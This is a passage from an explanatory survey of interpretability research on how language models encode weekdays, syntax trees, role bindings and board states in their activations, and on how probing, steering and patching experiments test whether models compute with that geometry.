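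Models can process such points without difficulty. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a mixture of the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked whether the mixture was red, the answer shifted smoothly between yes and no as they changed the proportions. When they asked for its most common colour, Llama 3 and some other models answered "green" for intermediate mixtures. Marro and colleagues conclude that language models assign meaning to points between words. But apples and bananas can both be green, so a blend of the two words might favour that answer even if the model has no concept of a fruit between the two.

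A network is a smooth function, so it gives some intermediate output for almost any intermediate input. Gupta and colleagues therefore call a representation continuous only if ordinary inputs produce activations between the known points and those activations affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values would.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied how the shape of a model's activations affects what the model does. They put 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" to Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers. They then averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer and fitted a spline through the seven averages.

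They then fitted a second spline to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two lists p and q as

d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no overlap. The outputs also formed a circle, because when the model favoured one day, it gave most of the remaining probability to the days next to it.

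Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99. When Wurgaft and colleagues used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlation with distances along the output curve was 0.89. The 0.99 correlation is less impressive than it looks because most of the points compared were interpolated. They added four points from the fitted curves for each of the 21 pairs of days. Two closed curves that pass through the same seven days in the same order, at fairly even intervals, would agree closely even if the model never produced an activation between the days.

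The steering experiment provides causal evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps and recorded the model's outputs. When they followed the curve from Monday to Friday, the probability shifted to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between days that were not adjacent, which they call "teleportation". Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a shorter account from the interpretability company behind the work, adds that some predictions on the straight path were not days of the week.

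They scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from the curve fitted to normal outputs. The average score was 0.34 for curved paths and 0.93 for straight ones. Some of this difference may come from how much of the activation each method changed, rather than from the shape of the path. Curved steering changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest, while straight steering replaced the whole activation, including everything specific to the prompt.

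Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). They concluded that the geometry of activations is "not merely incidental" and that steering should follow it.

This conclusion is about control. Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, the model divides its probability between the two answers, and that point need not represent a time between them. We should expect the probabilities to shift gradually so close to the output. For example, if the log-odds of Monday against Tuesday fall steadily from 4 to −4 along the path, the probability of Monday is 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% at the midpoint, 12% at three quarters and 2% at the end.

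### Seven regions of low sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues steered much earlier in the model, so that later layers had time to respond. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the weekday token in layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop, in layer 28 of the first two models and layer 42 of GPT-2 XL. If the original activation is a and the average for its day is c, the steered activation is

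a + σ(u) − c

which keeps whatever is specific to the sentence. They avoided arithmetic questions because those push the model to output one of seven words. At the point where Llama answers such a question, the names of the days receive 73.9% of the next-token probability, compared with 2.1% at the full stop in the new sentences.

When researchers steered around the weekday circle at a constant speed, the model responded in steps. The output probabilities and the activations in late layers changed little near each day and quickly between days, and this difference grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 changed the outputs much more smoothly.

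Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly with the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each coordinate of the early activation on each coordinate of the late one. They calculated its overall size at points inside, on and outside the circle. In Llama, they found seven regions of low sensitivity, each centred on a day and extending inwards and outwards like a spoke. Earlier research suggests that activations from ordinary inputs lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. The higher sensitivity between the spokes therefore suggests that the model does not normally produce activations there.

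The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Model | Change around the circle | Change towards or away from the centre | Change in an unrelated direction | All directions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

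The large values in the first column are the least surprising, since any process that decides between two days will respond most strongly near the border between them. Higher sensitivity in unrelated directions is more specific evidence that the points between days are abnormal. That increase is small in Llama, larger in Mistral and absent in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity is a reliable sign of normal activations.

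The difference in prompts does not explain why the two experiments disagree, because the steps reappeared when Gupta and colleagues used the arithmetic questions and steered the weekday token at layer 2. The effects of layer and token are harder to separate. Steering the weekday in the question worked in about 70% of cases up to layer 14 and stopped working by layer 22. Steering at the last token had no effect until layer 18, because the answer had not yet formed there. One experiment therefore changed the day the question mentions, while the other changed the answer the model was about to give. The same model could respond in steps to the first change and smoothly to the second.

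### The names of the days

The days' names are separate tokens, which alone might produce the steps. Even when the names are very unlikely to come next, their scores change considerably as the activation moves around the circle. Gupta and colleagues therefore removed 14 tokens from the output, each day's name with and without a space before it, and recalculated the probabilities of the remaining tokens. The overall effect became much smaller but still had seven peaks.

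Gupta and colleagues also found the sevenfold pattern in random sets of 14 tokens. It was strongest in tokens unrelated to weekdays, whose output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens. The scores for the weekday names did not follow the pattern, since each name's score peaked near its own day. They conclude that the names amplify the pattern but do not explain it.

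These controls deal only with the output, but the input also consists of separate words. At layer 2, the activation for "Monday" is the word's own vector plus whatever two or three layers have added. The training data contained seven day names and nothing in between. The seven states at this layer may therefore reflect the vocabulary more than how the model represents time.

### Looking for something between the days

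Points between two days on the circle would most obviously represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was 3pm on Monday", with 22 different hours, and recorded the activation at the name of the day. If the circle represented time continuously through the week, each day would take up about 51 degrees, and going from noon to midnight would shift the activation by about 26 degrees. The largest shift was 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44.33 and 59.81 degrees apart. Early hours did move the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

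A small shift could still represent time on a compressed scale, so a second experiment is more informative. Gupta and colleagues used 84 prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and calculated the average hour the model predicted. Moving the weekday activation halfway to a neighbouring day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction that separates "late" from "early", but does not run along the circle, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the circle, which contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours.

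A point between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and recorded the activation at the full stop. As the preference weakened, the activations moved straight from one day towards the centre of the circle. With an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the prompt left no doubt about the day, but their angle was no further from that of the nearest day. An average over all the prompts could still lie at an angle between two days, even if hardly any individual activation did.

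For days two or three apart, movement around the circle was always unlikely, because the point halfway between Monday and Wednesday is Tuesday. Neighbouring days are the better test. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with five other kinds of wording, the activations for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. Wurgaft and colleagues report a compatible result from a larger Llama model, which was less certain when questions added more days. The average activations for these questions formed separate circles, stacked roughly into a cylinder, so uncertainty and the day varied in different directions.

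Finally, Gupta and colleagues looked for intermediate activations in ordinary text. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used 16,879 of them to find the plane of the circle and analysed the other 32,799. The gaps between days seemed full at first, because an activation's typical distance from its day's average was 0.65 times the circle's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

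To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven resulting activations. This removes any shift common to all seven days, but it would not remove a rotation, which moves days on opposite sides of the circle in opposite directions and leaves their average unchanged. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Most of the apparent filling therefore came from contexts that shifted the whole circle.

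This is good evidence that the activation for a day's name rarely moves around the circle, but weaker evidence about other tokens. In a phrase such as "the night between Monday and Tuesday", a token after both names might carry an intermediate value. However, the circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size at tokens after a day's name, so any such value would be harder to find.

### Seven states and analog representation

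Seven separate states can be analog under most of the accounts discussed earlier, which do not require analog representation to be continuous. The week has no day between Monday and Tuesday, so a circle of seven states in calendar order can mirror the cycle of the days completely, even if the points between them mean nothing.

One could also say that the circle represents continuous time at a resolution of one day, like the ticking watch in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* but with one tick a day. The separate direction for the hour fits this description, since many watches also show the day in a window and the time with hands.

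The step-like responses are a bigger problem under Lee, Myers and Rabin's rulebound theory, which does not count a list as analog just because its entries are in order. If later layers applied a rule to the angle, a point halfway between two days should have an effect roughly halfway between the effects of those days. The layer 2 results look more like what a list of seven entries would produce. If the model does use such a list, Shea would also regard the seven regions as arbitrary symbols.

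The evidence does not fully support that description either. Sensitivity is lower at the days but not zero, and the difference is slight in GPT-2 XL. When answering a question, the model also gives the neighbours of its preferred day more probability than distant days, which we would have no reason to expect if the days were arbitrary symbols. Later layers may therefore read the circle partly as if using a list and partly as if following a rule.

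### Quantities that really are continuous

Gupta and colleagues point out that discrete states are especially likely for a concept with only seven values, so the weekday results do not show that models represent latitude, age or colour in discrete states. But for other quantities too, neither a smooth fitted curve nor smooth steering near the output is enough to establish continuity.

Quantities with many values allow a better test, because researchers can fit a curve to some values and predict where the others will fall. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curve to ages from 10 to 100, and steering along it kept the outputs closer to normal than steering in a straight line did. But the curve passes through the averages for all 91 ages. If they had left out 37, they could have checked whether its average fell where the curve predicted, between 36 and 38.

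They also studied a small video model trained on a game in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. The car's position is continuous, and they fitted the curve to activations from frames throughout its range. When they steered along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill, while steering along a straight path produced blurred or ambiguous frames. This is stronger evidence for meaningful intermediate points than the weekday experiment, because the frames show the car in intermediate positions. The correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activation and behaviour curves is less informative, because they calculated the "behaviour" from distances between activations.

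Even continuous quantities usually enter a language model through separate words. If researchers steered the activation for "Oslo" towards the one for "Cairo" at an early layer, later layers might respond in steps because no word corresponds to the points between the two activations. This could happen even if a later layer represents each city's latitude on a continuous scale.

A fairer test would use a token that does not name the value, such as the commas in Sarfati and colleagues' number lists, where the activations encoded Llama's estimate of the mean. Researchers could compare lists with means of 400, 405 and 410 and check whether the activations for 405 fall between the other two. They could then steer from 400 to 410 in an early layer where the estimate is already present. If the model's predictions changed steadily, and matched its normal predictions for 405 at the point where the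 activations for 405 lie, the result would meet both conditions that the weekday circle seems to fail.

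## Relations encoded within a sentence or a single activation

The weekday circle and the maps of cities combine activations from separate prompts and preserve relations that hold whatever a text is about, such as Tuesday following Monday. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, found this kind of order even across different subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, the differences among vectors for phrases such as "icy water" and "boiling water" were arranged similarly to the differences among the matching Celsius temperatures. The rank correlation was 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the pairings of phrases and temperatures.

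A sentence can also describe a relation that holds only on one occasion, such as a dog chasing a cat in a story. To continue the story, a model has to track which animal is chasing the other, and no permanent arrangement of animal words contains that information.

### Why a set of directions is not enough

Suppose an activation is the sum of one vector for each concept in a sentence, with (1, 2) for "dog", (3, 1) for "cat" and (0, 4) for "chases". The sum is (4, 7) for both "The dog chases the cat" and "The cat chases the dog", because the order of addition doesn't change the result. A probe might detect all three concepts in this activation, but no probe could determine which animal chases which. Cognitive scientists call the task of connecting each element with its position the *binding problem*.

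A model could avoid the problem by using separate directions for "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased". With 10,000 nouns and ten positions, it would need 100,000 directions. If those directions were unrelated, what the model learned about dogs as chasers would not help it with dogs being chased.

Two other solutions are more efficient. The relation could hold between the activations of different tokens, as a distance holds between two dots on a map, or the model could build each combination inside one activation from reusable parts. There is some evidence for both.

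### Distances in a parse tree

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the word "store" comes just before "was", but it is four steps away in the tree, while "chef" is only one step away. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the activations of the early language models ELMo and BERT preserve these distances. Their *structural probe* learns a single matrix B such that, for any two words i and j in a sentence,

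‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the words' activations. Training adjusts B to bring the two sides close together on sentences that people have parsed by hand. To get a tree for a new sentence, the researcher joins up all the words using the links with the smallest total distance.

In "Dogs chase small cats", both nouns depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "cats". Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 0, 6) for "dogs", (0, 0, 0, 0) for "chase", (0, 1, 1, 2) for "small" and (0, 1, 0, 6) for "cats". The fourth coordinate encodes something unrelated to grammar, and B removes it.

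| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| small, cats | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| chase, small | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| dogs, small | 3 | 19 | 3 |

Before B is applied, the shortest links would wrongly join "dogs" to "cats" and "chase" to "small". After B is applied, the three links of length 1 are exactly those in the tree.

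*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the method, reports that squared distances worked considerably better than ordinary ones. A possible reason is that ordinary distances can't fit every tree exactly. If two words are each one unit from a verb and two units from each other, they must be on opposite sides of it. A verb with three dependents would need three points that are all opposite one another, which is impossible. Squared distances can fit any tree exactly if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, as in the example.

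Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for both models but not for simpler baselines. The distance between two transformed activations is a magnitude that grows with the number of steps, so the code would be analog on Maley's account, although steps come only in whole numbers.

The reading step is short but needs two activations. As with distances on a flat map, an attention head could compare them if its matrices Q and K both equalled B and the squared lengths were also available. Tree distance would then be explicit for that head. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026), a recent application of the method, follows Hewitt and Manning in limiting the output of B to 64 dimensions, which is few enough for a typical head.

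### Whether the probe learns the tree

Critics of such results worry that a probe trained on thousands of parsed sentences learns grammar from them instead of finding it in the activations. The structural probe's design limits how much it can learn. It applies the same matrix to each word's vector separately and combines words only by subtraction, so it cannot apply a rule such as "attach an adjective to the next noun" unless the activations already encode which noun that is. It also fails on ELMo's lowest layer, where a word's vector is the same in every sentence.

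In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) added a control in which the probe had to learn randomly generated trees. For BERT's largest version, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.843 for real trees in new sentences, but 0.242 for random trees, even on the training sentences. They suspect that the probe reached 0.242 by learning properties that all trees share. For example, if two words are each one step from a third, they must be two steps from each other.

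Limisiewicz and Mareček also split B into a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged, and a list of scaling factors, one for each rotated direction. Most of the factors shrank to zero during training, leaving 189 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions for distances in the grammatical tree. They trained the same rotation to recover a second tree, which groups words by meaning, so that "dog" falls under "animal". The directions for grammar and meaning did not overlap. The distance between two whole activations therefore mixes at least two relations, and recovering either one requires the right matrix.

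These controls make memorization unlikely, but they do not show that the model organizes sentences by this tree, because the researcher chose the tree and trained B to find it.

### Adding direction to distance

Even a perfect structural probe could not determine who chases whom in "Dogs chase cats" and "Cats chase dogs", because both sentences have the same tree distances, with each noun one step from the verb. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that such distances determine a tree completely, but the links in that tree have no direction. Hewitt and Manning therefore trained a second probe in which the squared length ‖Bh‖² approximates a word's depth below the main verb. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) explains that these depths identify which of two linked words depends on the other. But the subject and the object are at the same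 depth, so the probes still cannot distinguish the two sentences.

The *polar probe* uses both the length and the direction of the difference between two activations. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) first applied it to grammar, and *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extended it to relations that a text describes. The probe learns a matrix B and one direction pᵣ for each type of relation r. A short difference B(hᵢ − hⱼ) means that the things represented by hᵢ and hⱼ are directly related, and the angle between that difference and pᵣ indicates the type of relation.

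Suppose "follows" corresponds to the direction (1, 0) and "helps" to (0, 1). If B places the pilot at (1, 0) and the teacher at (0, 0), the pilot's position minus the teacher's is (1, 0), so the pilot follows the teacher. If they swap places, the difference is (−1, 0), so the teacher follows the pilot. With the original positions, if the teacher also helps a farmer, the farmer is at (0, −1). The pilot is then about 1.41 units from the farmer but only 1 from the teacher, which is consistent with no sentence relating the pilot and farmer directly.

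Diego-Simón and colleagues wrote descriptions of five kinds of structure: the order of mathematical variables, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, family trees and metro maps. They shuffled the sentences and randomly chose between equivalent phrasings, such as "left of" and "right of". They also listed all the names again in a fixed order at the end and probed those tokens, because related things tend to be mentioned close together in the description itself.

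In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe worked best around layers 12 to 15. Its predicted distances had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the true distances in structures it had not seen, and the correlation for the type of relation was about 0.50 to 0.70. With random weights, both correlations were close to zero. Performance declined as structures grew. For social relations and metro maps, adding two items cut the score for relation type by more than half. Names absent from the probe's training data also reduced the scores substantially, while new wordings for the relations had a modest effect.

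For objects on a grid, the representation is close to a paper map. All the objects are present in one prompt, and the displacement between two activations represents the displacement between two objects. The prompts instructed the model to infer grid coordinates, but removing that instruction lowered the scores only modestly.

Kinship is a worse fit, because vectors add up to the same result in any order. Someone's mother's father and father's mother are different people, but a step in the "mother" direction and a step in the "father" direction lead to the same point in either order. Diego-Simón and colleagues accept that a flat space can represent such structures only locally. An accurate probe for family trees would therefore have to rely on something other than a consistent map, and they suspect that part of the probe's success comes from names that indicate gender.

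The direction of a relation is also easier to read than it seems, because projecting the difference between two activations onto pᵣ is the same as projecting each one and subtracting. On the order of variables, the probe reached its best score for relation type with only two dimensions. Each token may simply encode its own position on a scale. If so, comparing two positions would show which variable is larger, without computing a distance.

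Adding a relation's direction to the activation of the correct answer made that answer more likely, and subtracting the direction made it less likely. But this result, like those from other edits to a single activation, does not establish that the model uses the relations.

Kobrosly (2026), an independent researcher, tried to get around this problem in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* by moving the activations of several tokens at once. The prompts contained a grid of YES and NO markers, and changing the markers changed the correct answer. In Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, shifting all the marker activations by the same amount hardly affected the answer. Giving them the relative arrangement they had in the other version of the prompt changed the answer to match that version. This seems to favour relations, but a list of separate markers would produce the same result,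 because the new arrangement also changes individual markers by moving an activation for YES to where the one for NO would have been.

### Binding a filler to a role

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed *tensor product representations* to encode structure within a single vector. A structure consists of *fillers*, such as "dog" and "cat", that occupy *roles*, such as chaser and chased. The encoding has three steps.

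1. Give every filler and every role a vector. Let "dog" be (1, 2) and "cat" be (3, 1), as before. Let the chaser role be (1, 1) and the chased role (1, −1).
2. Bind each filler to its role by multiplying every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. The result is a small table of numbers, which mathematicians call the outer product.
3. Add up the tables.

| | First row | Second row |
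|---|---|---|
| Dog as chaser | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Cat as chased | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: the dog chases the cat | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum: the cat chases the dog | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

The two sentences now have different encodings. To find the chaser, a reader averages the two numbers in each row. For the first sentence this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the vector for "dog". Taking half the difference gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the vector for "cat". This step, called *unbinding*, recovers the word vectors exactly if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

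The sum can be written as a single list of numbers, like any other activation, and unbinding is a weighted sum of its coordinates. A linear probe can therefore read who the chaser is in one step. One unit could even detect the whole event by adding the evidence that the chaser is a dog to the evidence that the chased is a cat, and responding only when the total is above a threshold. But no weighted sum can determine whether the chaser and the chased are the same kind of animal, because with only dogs and cats this is the exclusive-or problem again.

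### The Othello board

The board game Othello is a good test of this theory, since each square can be a role and its contents a filler. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games in 2022, and in 2023 Nanda and colleagues introduced linear probes that classify pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. The probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of every square on the 64-square board. The probes do not show whether these directions have anything in common.

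Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, a study presented at the ICML machine learning conference, trained a probe with three parts. It learns an embedding (a vector) rₛ for each square s and an embedding f_c for each state c, which they call a colour even when the square is empty. It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a *binding matrix* T. The probe's score for colour c on square s is

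score(s, c) = rₛᵀ T f_c

With 52 dimensions for squares and two for colours, the probe was 99% accurate, like the separate linear probes, with only 58% as many parameters. To check whether this was possible just because the 192 directions contain some kind of redundancy, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg compressed the linear probes by a standard method that does not separate squares from colours. With about the same number of parameters as the three-part probe, the compressed probes were only 85% accurate. Directions reconstructed from the three-part probe were also very similar to those of the separately trained linear probes.

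The colour embeddings separated empty from occupied squares along one axis and the two players along another. The square embeddings partly reproduced the board's layout. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the embeddings were adjacent to it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their embeddings were. On the same boards, the figure was 24% for a probe trained on artificial activations in which every square and colour had its own random vector. The way pieces cluster in real games therefore accounts for some of the match with the board's layout, but less than half.

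Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg used the embeddings to change individual squares in the model's activations, and its predicted moves then fitted the altered board almost perfectly. Editing with the ordinary linear directions worked just as well, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses the shared structure. They explicitly do not claim that the model performs tensor products or has separate components for squares and colours.

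A reader can determine the state of any square in one step. But whether two squares are adjacent is the same in every game, so an activation need not encode it. Adjacency would appear in how the directions for different squares relate. A later layer could use these relations if its response to one square partly extended to neighbouring squares, but Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg did not look for such a layer.

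### Building probes from bindings

If language models bind fillers to roles, we should be able to derive a working linear probe from the bindings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* did this for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using the activation at the full stop. It first fitted filler vectors, role vectors and a final linear map so that together they matched the model's activations as closely as possible. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in three large language models and more than 90% in three models designed to encode whole texts.

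To build a probe for the subject, the researcher reverses the final linear map, unbinds the subject role and compares the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so multiplying their matrices together gives the weights of a single linear probe. The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. In small networks that processed lists of numbers, both kinds of probe were less accurate at the same positions in the list.

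The constructed probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors, which suggests that the representations of "actor" in the two positions have something in common. Ordinary probes, trained separately, could not have revealed this. The bindings also imply that replacing one element changes the activation by the same amount whatever the other elements are. In the small networks, the activation for the list (2, 1, 7), minus the one for (3, 1, 0), plus the one for (3, 5, 0), was closest to the one for (2, 5, 7). This kind of arithmetic gave the right list 99.2% of the time.

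In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model still works when such bindings replace its activations. They gave the open model GPT-OSS-20b tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, and replaced its activations for the input at every layer with fitted combinations of roles and fillers. With the best choice of roles, its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

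Editing parts of the activations can also move a word to a new role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the edit subtracted the part representing "polite" as the object's adjective and added the part representing "polite" as the subject's adjective. The model then usually behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%. When only the token of the affected word was edited, replacing one word with another worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role became much less reliable. This suggests that information about structure is spread over several tokens.

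A set of bindings could be fitted even if the model used a list in which every combination has its own unrelated vector. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving some combinations, such as the letter C in third place, out of the fitting and then predicting activations that contained them. If the model used a list, the remaining letters could only be matched with the empty places at random, which would succeed one time in six with three missing combinations. The method did substantially better than chance for the language models' full-stop activations and for nearly all of the small networks.

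### Hierarchies

Tensor products assume the relevant roles are known, and they usually encode relations between things in the prompt. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for relations to things not in the prompt, such as Osaka being part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia. For each level of a hierarchy, they used a linear map to approximate the model's computation from an item to its parent, such as from "Osaka" to "Japan". Reversing the map gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". They then assigned each item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's activation.

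In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 68% of places, 52% of research topics, 72% of organisms, 89% of people and 93% of organizations. For places, the maps were fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Swapping one parent's direction for another changed which of the two the model preferred in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the subject. For example, after one such edit the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. The relevant information took up roughly 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Each subject had its own subspace, although the hierarchies inside these subspaces had similar shapes.

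A parent can therefore often be read in one step, but the whole hierarchy is less explicit than in a diagram. On a map, a dot inside Japan is automatically inside Asia. Sakata and colleagues' readings for different levels could contradict each other, so they resemble a set of labels more than a set of nested regions. The readings placed Leping, a Chinese city, in India but also in Eastern Asia, and classified the dolphin correctly as a cetacean but then as a fish. The model had answered multiple-choice questions about these relations correctly, so the errors come from the readout or from how the activations encode the levels.

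### Symbolic structure or analog code

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that neural networks develop symbolic structure. The bindings work like a sentence, in which the same word can fill different positions and keep its meaning. No relation between the vectors resembles chasing, and unbinding does not depend on which vectors stand for which fillers. The system would work equally well if "dog" were (3, 1) and "cat" were (1, 2) throughout, just as Paul Revere's lantern code would have worked with its two signals swapped.

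McCoy and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that for complex sentences, a separate network trained to reconstruct each sentence from a language model's activation at the full stop did better, often by a large margin, when it received the fitted bindings instead. They conclude that the activations are a noisy version of an exact symbolic structure. However, the fitting also removes everything unrelated to the words and their positions, which could help the network whether the underlying code is symbolic or analog.

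The best argument for an analog interpretation is that binding works with any filler, including a continuous quantity. For example, if the filler for Oslo's latitude is 60, the filler for Cairo's is 30, and their role vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), then the combined activation is 60 × (1, 1) + 30 × (1, −1) = (90, 30). The second coordinate is the difference in latitude between the two cities, and it would change smoothly if either latitude did. This is a tensor product representation, but its contents are analog, like the height of the liquid in a thermometer. Roles can also have an order, as the embeddings for Othello squares partly do.

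The two interpretations predict different results for intermediate roles. In the complex sentences, roles based on a word's place in the sequence fitted the full-stop activations much better than roles based on grammar. Places in a sequence have an order, unlike "subject" and "object", so a researcher could bind a word to the average of the vectors for second and fourth place. An analog code for position should make the model treat that word as third, whereas purely symbolic roles would give no reason to expect third place rather than second, fourth or a confused answer. McCoy and colleagues changed only whole words and whole roles, so the results of their edits are compatible with both interpretations.

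The polar code is more map-like than the tensor product, because it uses a relation between two activations to represent a relation between two things. In a tensor product, "chases" would normally be one more filler, in the role of the verb. A model could use both codes at once. It might bind "ball" and "plane", as symbols, to their places in a sentence, while the tokens for the ball and the plane also encoded positions on a grid.

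## Whether models compute with the geometry that probes find

A model's activations can contain a map, a circle or a set of bindings that no later layer uses. Premise 5 of the inference from probe to map is that the model's processing depends on the relations among its activations, so testing it requires experiments that change the activations and measure the effects. The results differ between tasks, and sometimes between steps of a single task. For example, Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, but to work out which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February.

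### Patching, steering and subspace search

In *activation patching*, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other, and see how the answer changes. Copying a whole activation can show that it carries information the later layers use, but not which part of it matters or in what format. Researchers therefore often copy only the part that lies along certain directions. If the columns of a matrix R are perpendicular directions of length one, the new activation is

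h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

where h₁ is the original activation and h₂ is the source of the patch. With the single direction (1, 0), patching from (10, 1) into (4, 7) gives (10, 7).

Hu and colleagues point out that patching results can vary with the choice of the second prompt and the measure of success. They use zebra finches to illustrate why removing a component can also give misleading results. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a finch's singing, but after a permanent lesion the bird recovers. Similarly, when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components can partly compensate. So a small effect doesn't prove that a component was unimportant, and a large one may come partly from disruption elsewhere.

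Steering along a successful probe's direction can produce activations unlike the model's normal ones, and the model may not use that direction at all. For example, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small transformer to report the largest number so far in a list. A linear probe predicted each number from its vector with an R² of 0.981, but the probe's direction was about 78 degrees from the direction that mattered for comparing numbers.

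*Distributed alignment search* finds directions by training R. Researchers state a hypothesis, for example that the model adds a month and an offset. They then freeze the model and adjust R until patching along its columns produces the answers that the hypothesis predicts. If the search has found where the model encodes the month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". The score is the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

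The search can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that a direction fitted to 16 examples worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so they used 128 examples instead. Testing on new examples may not reveal a subtler problem. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, repeat an earlier warning that patching a subspace can activate parallel pathways. Suppose an activation's first coordinate tracks the month but has no effect on later computation. The second coordinate is always zero, but changing it would affect the answer. Patching along the diagonal from (8, 0) into (2, 0) gives (5, 3). The second coordinate now changes the answer by an amount that depends on the month, although the model never stored the month there.

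Because of these weaknesses, the most convincing studies combine several interventions with evidence from the model's own weights.

### Six months after August

The circle of months seems well suited to adding months. Each month takes up 30 degrees, so adding six months to August is a half turn to February. Karkada and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that circular representations let models do this kind of arithmetic efficiently. Small transformers trained only on modular addition do use circles.

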